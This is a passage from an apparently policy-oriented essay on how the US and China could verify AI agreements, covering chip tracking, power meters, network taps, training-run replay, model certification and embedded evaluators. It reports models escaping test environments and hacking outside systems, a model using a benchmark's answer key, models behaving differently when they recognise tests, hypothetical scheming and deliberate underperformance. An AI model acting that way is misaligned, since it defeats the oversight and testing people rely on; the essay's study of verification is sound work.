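A body could record each new chip as it left the factory, as the draft treaty proposes, and follow it to its buyer. Continuations argues that this would be easier than tracking nuclear material, because the supply chain has only a few chokepoints. The records would show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not where the chips went afterwards. For chips made in China, the body would depend on figures from the Chinese government.

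The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors after sale and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress may soon pass it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

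The simplest way to track a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, that it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology. This largely settles whether the technology works on a cooperative customer's chips, but not whether it would work against a government that wanted to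 fool it.

The Chip Security Act is also less strict than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, examines the version that a House committee passed in March and finds that location signals are only one of several permitted methods. Another is "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, but a buyer who knows the date of an audit can move chips in or out beforehand. Any inspectorate that announced its visits would have the same problem. The Commerce Department would have a year to bring in the requirement.

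Even a perfect tracking system shows only where a chip is. Some Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, so a chip can stay at its declared location in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it to train a model. A joint body would also need a more balanced list of chips than the American one, which is meant to keep chips away from China. Beijing would want the list to include chips in Virginia, and Washington would want it to include chips made by Huawei.

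The two governments would then have to decide which hardware to list. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, points out that the most powerful gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Registering every gamer's computer would be excessive, but exempting gaming cards and older chips would leave a lot of computing power outside the rules. The study suggests that manufacturers could limit what gaming cards can do for AI.

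Once a body has a list of chips, it can ask each country to declare the sites that hold them and then look for undeclared sites. Continuations notes that data centres of a gigawatt or more are visible from space and give off unmistakable heat. A 46-megawatt site is much less obvious, since plenty of factories use that much electricity. A satellite image can show a building, a substation and cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside are doing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images would mainly make false declarations risky, because a government could not be sure which of its buildings the other side had noticed.

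### Seeing what the chips are doing

An inspector inside a data centre can count racks, compare serial numbers with the register and check that nobody has broken the seals. These checks do not show which program is running, so the inspector would learn more from the staff. Baker and colleagues propose interviews, programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence work. A secret run on 33,000 chips needs many people to keep quiet, but a state can choose loyal staff and intimidate the rest. It is unclear how often these methods would catch a determined government.

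A checker can use power meters to estimate roughly how much computing a site has done, then compare that with the work the owner has declared. A large shortfall in declared work suggests that some was left out. This method detects large violations well but small ones poorly. If the owner of the 46-megawatt site could account for 99% of its work over 100 days, the missing 1% would be 10^24 operations, the ceiling for a whole training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A one-gigawatt site would hold about 700,000 of the same chips, and 1% of them could reach that ceiling in under five days. Even a run of 10^26 operations would be only about 5% of what the larger site could do in 100 days.

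Network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, reveal more. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, while chips that answer separate users' questions usually exchange much less. A tap could therefore help inspectors tell training from ordinary use, and could show whether the traffic matched what the owner had declared. Inspectors could add taps to existing data centres. However, according to Baker and colleagues, proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

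Instruments built into the chips would show the most. Some chips can already block unapproved software from starting, and others could log their activity. But Harack and colleagues write that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an Nvidia chip had no hidden function, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Taps and meters avoid much of this difficulty because they do not need the latest technology, so American and Chinese engineers could build them together in an older factory and test them before use.

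### Replaying a run without seeing it

The most ambitious method is to make a developer prove what it did. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that uses cryptographic commitments, which are like fingerprints for data. A computer turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but if someone changes the file, the string no longer matches. Applied to a training run, the check could work like this:

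1. At regular intervals, the developer saves the state of the model, along with the data and code it is using. It gives the checker only the fingerprints.
2. After the run, the checker picks a few intervals at random.
3. The developer takes the real files for those intervals to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and both guard. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, so the developer cannot substitute others.
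4. The computers repeat the training for each chosen interval and compare the result with the next saved state.
5. The checker learns whether the results agree, and nothing else leaves the building.

The checker can catch a large falsification by repeating a small part of the run. Suppose the developer divides its run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 100 of them. Repeating 22 at random gives about a 90% chance of hitting at least one false interval. If the developer falsifies only 10, the checker has to repeat about 200 for the same chance. That is a fifth of the run and would need a very large neutral data centre.

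Repeating a computation does not always give the same answer, because tiny differences in timing and rounding add up. The checker therefore has to accept results that are close enough, which leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues want better tests to detect data and code designed to pass a partial replay. Even without cheating, a successful replay proves only that the declared run happened as described. The developer could have trained another model on other chips, so the body would still need the register, the meters and the taps.

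A cheaper form of monitoring could settle some disputes over claims that outsiders cannot now check. In November Anthropic said it had postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the actual one. If Anthropic had given an evaluator a fingerprint of its schedule in advance, it could later prove what the schedule had been, and a meter at the data centre could show when the work began.

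Some of this technology already works on a small scale. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that outsiders cannot read. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each side inspected the code and then ran it on private data without revealing that data to the others. Keeping the data private protects the checker as well as the company. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the test could train its model to pass.

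Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China. This matters for a joint body because its members would be the two governments most able to break confidential computing.

### How a fixed limit loses its grip

Training a model of a given capability may become easier to hide. If the computation required keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, a model that now takes 33,000 chips to train in 100 days will in two years take about 3,700. Those chips would draw about 5 megawatts, a load that is easy to hide among ordinary industrial buildings.

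The rate at which better methods and data reduce the computation needed for training is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Their largest runs were a ten-millionth the size of a 10^26-operation run, and they judged the models on easy tests, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

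A public contest points to a faster rate. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on standard hardware. Their record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold gain in about two years, or at least fivefold a year. Contestants can tune their methods to one small task, which probably flatters the figure. For the 10^26 run, these rates would give the following numbers of chips, with the run always lasting 100 days:

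| Computation needed falls each year by | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 33,000 | 17,000 | 9,200 | 4,800 |
| Threefold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 1,200 |
| Fivefold | 33,000 | 6,600 | 1,300 | 260 |

In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict unseen text before they receive any further training. A lower loss is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. An improvement that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate now takes about eight months.

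This does not mean that the chip counts in the table are shrinking seven times faster, because developers can lower the loss with more computation or better methods. OpenAI credits both, and a limit would catch only the extra computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that part of the change comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Still, it would be rash to assume that threefold a year is a pessimistic estimate.

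On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored chips might soon be enough for dangerous models. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, probably took more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that methods introduced in 2026 cut the computation needed to match the first version of Fable 5 from about 3 × 10^26 operations to 10^26.

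If that guess is right, a limit of 10^26 would still constrain the most capable models, but only barely and not for long. The body could lower the limit every year to keep up. After two years at the threefold rate, the limit would be about 10^25, and the rules would cover many more companies and much smaller sites. The body would also have to define an operation. Nesov notes that Nvidia's newest chips do 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so a careless definition could loosen the limit severalfold.

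Another approach is to limit a model's pretraining loss instead of the computation used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models well enough. More efficient training would not loosen such a limit. But a checker would need to use the same test text for every company, and the companies would have to split words into pieces the same way. Microsoft has shown that this is possible by measuring its own model on OpenAI's test text. The checker would also need to keep its text secret, or a developer could train on something similar.

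### What limits on training miss

After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic opposes using loss as the only measure because it does not reflect this stage at all. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compares three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

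According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also warns that developers facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would use the time to find better training methods. A limit on total operations would be better, as long as it counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Training limits do not count the compute used to run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of ability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. A company can make such a model more effective by giving it longer to think or by running many copies. Under the draft treaty, a country that had stopped training could therefore still improve the performance of its existing models.

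Monitoring could also miss training spread over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to train a model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The 33,000-chip run could then be split across 20 sites, each with about 1,650 chips and drawing 2.3 megawatts. A body that monitored only large sites would miss them all, although the register could still reveal that 33,000 chips were undeclared.

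The most serious gap is AI that does AI research. Thousands of agents can suggest ideas, write code and run small experiments, none of which comes near a training limit. The better methods that result make the limit less effective. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thinks AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

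A checker would have to ask different questions to track the pace of AI development inside a lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. Anthropic compiles the figures itself for now but plans to let outside evaluators check them from inside the company.

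Instruments could verify compliance with some rules. A watchdog might use them to confirm, for example, that a company's research computers were running only an approved model. Instruments alone could not enforce rules that depend on what a model is used for. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next, for instance, exempts safety work. Instruments might detect that the model was running, but somebody would still have to read the researchers' requests to decide whether they were about safety. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory, or American inspectors in a Chinese one, would then be reading the laboratory's most valuable secrets.

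### How ready the methods are

The methods that could start soonest rely on people and paperwork, while most methods that could show what a chip is computing are still being developed.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and location signals | Where chips are | Silent on who uses them and for what | Nvidia has the technology; US law pending |
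| Satellite images and power supply | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | Governments can start alone |
| Visits, interviews, whistleblowers | What staff know and inspectors see | Loyal or frightened staff | Could start soonest |
| Power meters | Total amount of computing | Small diversions | Needs development |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared use | Disguised programs | Pilot on one rack |
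| Features inside chips | Which programs ran | Distrust of the manufacturer | Partly on sale; doubtful against a great power |
| Partial replay | Whether a declared run is genuine | Undeclared runs elsewhere | Early pilots; no neutral data centre exists |

Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably evade the instruments until researchers solve a long list of problems. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that a body could do so after five years of serious effort. Taps and similar devices might take only several months of focused work to design and install. The two teams' views are closer than they appear, because a device that works within months might take years to secure against a hostile government.

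The trials so far are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, far fewer than 33,000. Amodo builds these tools, so it has a reason to be optimistic about them. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had called for such exercises, which are probably the best guide to whether any instrument would hold up in a real dispute.

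The main difficulty is that training may need far fewer chips over time. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, the capability that takes 33,000 chips today will take about 700 by mid-2030, five years after the Oxford study, and those chips will draw about one megawatt. That run would be too small for the methods of Baker and colleagues, which were designed for thousands of chips working for months. Harack and colleagues say their scheme would also work for small data centres, but a monitoring body would then need instruments in many more buildings.

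The governments could start work on the instruments much earlier than they would like, or they could use a rougher agreement to gain time. Continuations' cap on new gigawatts could be checked with little more than satellites, power records and visits. It would slow the growth of compute while engineers worked on something more exact, but it would not slow the development of better methods.

### What inspectors could steal

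Evidence that a country is keeping its promise may also make it less safe, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency–security tradeoff. Someone who copied a frontier model would have the result of a billion-dollar training run for almost nothing. An inspector could also learn a company's methods, what its customers are asking, or where a saboteur could best cut the power. The United States probably has more to lose from a stolen model, because Chinese companies publish many of theirs. China might worry more about revealing how few good chips it has and how well Huawei's perform.

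Monitoring tools create their own security risks. A network tap captures the data that passes between chips, so a compromised one would be an ideal way to steal a model. A neutral data centre would hold both countries' secrets, making it a target for any capable spy service. If chips had a built-in switch that could stop forbidden work, a rival might use it to shut down a country's AI in a crisis. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch, and monitoring only large-scale computing.

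Instruments can generally leak less than people. Harack points out that both sides can read all of a checking program's code and make sure that it sends out only the agreed answer, whereas an inspector cannot forget what was on a whiteboard. But the methods that depend on people could start soonest. A joint body that began work next year would therefore run a higher risk of espionage and get weaker evidence than one that relied on instruments.

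Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, inspectors had to catch at least a third of secret programmes in time if racing alone was worth 4, and 78% if it was worth 10. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 20% chance of catching a programme in time. If they were independent, together they would catch about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Adding three equally good and independent technical methods would raise the figure to about 74%. So three mediocre methods could be enough to support an agreement if racing alone was worth 4, but even six would fall just short if it was worth 10.

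The chances of detecting cheating would be lower if one trick defeated several methods at once. For example, a government that threatened its engineers' families would silence both whistleblowers and interviewees. Spying would do both countries some harm even if neither ever cheated. Foreign visits to laboratories probably aren't worth the secrets they would expose if the rule is modest, such as a ban on training models to design pathogens. They might be worth it for a limit on the race to superintelligence, if both governments believed the danger was real.

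Military data centres are the hardest to monitor, because neither government will let the other's inspectors in, and a government that wanted to cheat would put its forbidden training run there. The two governments could exempt only military sites below a certain size, and each could check the other's by metering the electricity entering them, without sending anyone inside. With a supply of 5 megawatts, a site would need about two and a half years to finish a training run of 10^26 operations. But if better methods kept cutting the computation needed threefold a year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 100 days by the end of 2028, so the agreement would have to lower the permitted supply every year.

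## Can AI models be tested and certified across the border?

Meters and chip registers can show how much computing went into a model, but not whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Finding that out requires testing the model, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to believe the result.

### Three things to certify

A joint body could certify a model's dangerous capabilities, the safeguards around it, or the practices of the company that built it.

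The body would certify capabilities by stating whether a model can do something dangerous, such as plan the production of a pathogen. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that testers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. One clear success is lasting proof that a model can do something. A failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because other testers with different prompts or tools may succeed later. A finding that it cannot would also lapse once anyone trained the model further.

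Safeguards are meant to stop a capable model from helping the wrong person, for example by refusing questions about pathogens. The body would certify that attackers with a given amount of skill and time had failed to get past them. If testers try 1,000 attacks and all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks would work, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. An attacker whose software tried 10,000 times might still succeed up to 30 times. The figure also covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

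A certificate for safeguards could expire quickly. Claude Fable 5 is a version of Claude Mythos with safeguards against sensitive hacking and biology requests. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the American government restricted foreign access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the restriction to fear that foreign adversaries could "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards. The certificate would also need to list which users the safeguards cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large group of users whom the safeguards did not cover.

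A company's practices include how it contains models during tests, protects them from theft and reports accidents. The evidence would come from documents, logs, interviews and visits. METR tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could judge the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. The study period ended on 16 March, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. A finding about March is weak evidence about July, so a body would have to repeat this work often or keep people on site.

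Of the three, practices are probably the most useful to certify, because the certificate would cover internal models that customers never see. The watchdog would also have to certify the testers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and broke into the systems of three organisations. If an American model escaped from a test that Chinese officials were running, or the reverse, the watchdog would have caused the kind of incident it was set up to prevent.

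### How far to trust a test result

Small changes in a test can change its result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

Tools make testing harder still. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and used the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model had flagged the questions as oddly specific and then identified the test they came from. Its score therefore reflected its skill at finding the key as well as at research. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to systems of several agents.

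Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In one evaluation, only about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts contained a statement that it might be in a test. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that testers who only read a model's answers will miss many cases of recognition.

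A model's ability to recognize a test matters if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, found that models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and another in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The problem may therefore be smaller for the many current Chinese models that are open-weight, though it would be unwise to assume the same of their successors.

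Vishwarupe and colleagues use a made-up example to show how badly a certificate could go wrong. A model passes because it schemes against its users or developers in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. But if the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of cases in ordinary use. Their measure of the difference is the rate in tests minus the rate in ordinary use, which here is 5 − 25 = −20 points.

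Repeating the same test would not reveal that a model behaves differently when tested. A model that behaves well in every test but never in ordinary use would average 50% across an equal mix of test-like and ordinary settings, the same as a model that behaves well half the time everywhere. To tell them apart, testers would have to compare the two settings directly, which requires records of real use or tasks that look like real work. A foreign tester who could only send in questions from outside would struggle to get either.

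A joint body could therefore say with much more confidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A certificate would mean only that a particular group of testers had found no danger. If governments treated it as proof of safety and relaxed their other controls, they could end up worse off than without testing.

### Sharing tests without sharing secrets

Two governments that distrust each other could arrange testing in several ways, and the arrangements that provide better evidence generally expose more.

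| Arrangement | What each government learns | What each reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests, private results | Which dangers the other tests for; how its own models do | Its testing methods |
| Common tests, shared results | How capable the other's models are, if the reports are honest | Its strengths and its gaps |
| Neutral tester | Whether the other's model passed | Little, if the tester is secure |
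| Evaluators inside companies | How the other's companies work | Possibly research methods and plans |

Common tests with private results would be easiest to agree on. Either government might discover something alarming about its own models, but it could keep that secret. If the governments shared results, the other country would learn of the danger from a high score on a hacking test, but its spies would also learn which model to steal.

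The two countries could share less than the full test results. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes hardware that records which tests a developer ran and at what points in training. The record could prove that the model met an agreed requirement without revealing the results. A developer might still cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it deploys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running both the test and the deployed model in protected hardware that can confirm the tested and deployed models are the same.

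A neutral tester could be a third country's institute or a sealed computer, like the one in the British institute's trial with Anthropic and OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the computer produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The test took under two hours, but it used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner expect that testing frontier models would take much more engineering.

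Private testing has since advanced. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a form of testing in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. Questions also leak by accident. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had Claude review the company's risk assessment and published Claude's criticisms, including that some tests had ended up in training data.

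Secret test questions also create a problem for the company, which would have to run a rival government's questions on its best model without seeing them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could limit what the questions can do, for example by letting the tester run the model but not copy its parameters. American or Chinese spies could still break the hardware's security.

Rivals can test models already on the market with little special access. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models through the API available to any software developer. Anthropic warned that many of its findings might not apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

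The United States can test Chinese models more easily than China can test American ones. American officials can download most Chinese models and test them without asking. The best American models are closed, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Beijing therefore has more to gain from a formal arrangement than Washington, which has less reason to hurry.

### The outside evaluators of 2026

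On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they could publish key findings about risks, incidents and the access they received, and the company would have no editorial control. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day. Both companies later signed the White House commitments, which include working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

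Agreeing on terms was harder. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. That would protect secrets but also stop an evaluator from comparing two companies at first hand.

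Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, internal access in October. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, has less access and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess.

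OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one large training run. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI approves in advance which employees evaluators may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack," where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet other employees and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. The blogger Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good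 Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. Certifying a company's practices would require that check.

Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo did win the valuable right to disclose any refusal to confirm the information and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of the deal.

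Time and staff are also short. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

All these disputes were between American companies and mostly American or British evaluators whom the companies had chosen. A Chinese evaluator at OpenAI, or an American one at Alibaba, would face the same disputes and also be suspected of spying. A more realistic plan is for each country to put its own evaluators inside its own companies and exchange their conclusions. Apollo's right to explain its limits would be useful here. If evaluators on both sides had to list what they asked to see but could not, Washington and Beijing could judge how far to trust each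 report.

### Tests that teach

A good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons needs experts to write questions about the hardest steps and a guide to the correct answers. Someone who stole the test could use it to learn how to make a weapon. A hacking test needs prompting methods that bring out everything a model can do, and an attacker would want those methods too.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety research can backfire. Such research can make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This method made models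 safer but also more capable. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable subjects for cooperation.

Under Sheehan's rule of favouring methods that add much safety and little capability, the two governments would share how to keep test questions secret, how many attempts to make and how to report a failure, but each would write its own dangerous questions. The results would be harder to compare, because one country's questions might be easier.

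The United States already shares some of its work on AI safety while keeping other parts secret. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting. The NNSA and Anthropic also developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and the method is being shared with other developers through an industry group, according to Asia Society. A filter makes a model safer without making it more capable, so it should pass Sheehan's test easily, but a rival who studied it would learn something about which questions American officials consider dangerous.

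Hacking would be a much less promising starting point for joint testing than biological weapons, which both governments want to keep away from terrorists. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of hacking ability, which the US government uses to decide what models it wants to examine before release. Publishing the test's threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do, so Washington is very unlikely to share the test with Beijing.

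### Who would do the testing

The American testing centre in the Commerce Department has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Private spending on evaluation could soon exceed the budgets of both the American centre, at about $15 million a year, and the British institute, at almost $90 million. Anthropic, which has a stake in the results, and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, about 13 times the American centre's budget.

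Politics has also weakened the centre. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a future report on a Chinese model would reflect the test results or the White House's wishes.

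Contractors could add testing capacity. In 2025 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. But developers who used the service could decide whether to share their results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Such testing might help a company improve its product, but a certificate would mean little if developers could withhold failed results.

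China divides the work among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and others, none of which specialises in testing frontier models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network that does no testing itself, though it looks like a counterpart to the American centre. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

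The governments could start before settling all this. Each could name one laboratory for one subject, such as biology, and the two laboratories could run the same harmless questions on the same published model and compare scores, as the American and British institutes have done in a joint exercise. This would cost little and reveal no secret model. If the laboratories could not agree about a model that anyone can download, nobody should rely on their certificates for models that only one of them has seen.

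### Certificates and copied files

Open-weight models are the hardest to certify because nobody controls the copies. The testing body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it tested, so that anyone could check whether their copy matched. But this would not stop someone from altering the model to help with a weapon and using it without a new certificate.

A certificate of the company's practices would be valid up to the day of release. A certificate of the model's safeguards would mean little after that, because users can delete a separate filter or retrain the model to stop refusing requests. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of these models an unsolved technical problem and suggest that the US and China work on it together.

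That leaves capabilities, and the body would have to test the most dangerous version of an open-weight model that others could make. Before release, testers would remove the safeguards, train the model further on dangerous material, give it useful tools and certify what it could do. The result would still become outdated as others found better ways to retrain the model. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable, but the developer of an open one can only publish a warning. An open-weight model should therefore have to pass by a wider margin.

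After a model is released, cloud companies could help by running only files with a recognised fingerprint and keeping filters around them. This would cover people who rent computers, but not a group with its own chips.

A rule against publishing any model that failed the worst-case test would apply equally to both countries but burden China more, since nearly all its models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Washington would also have to change its policy, because it has no such restriction and its 2025 AI Action Plan praised the "geostrategic value" of open models.

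Beijing has its own reason to accept a narrow rule, because terrorists could use a Chinese open-weight model against China. A rule limited to biological weapons would probably block few releases at first. As models improved, it would block more, and Chinese companies would begin to lose their main way of winning foreign users. Beijing would then probably want something in return, most obviously chips, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States should not even consider that trade.

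## What nuclear and arms-control inspection has achieved between rivals

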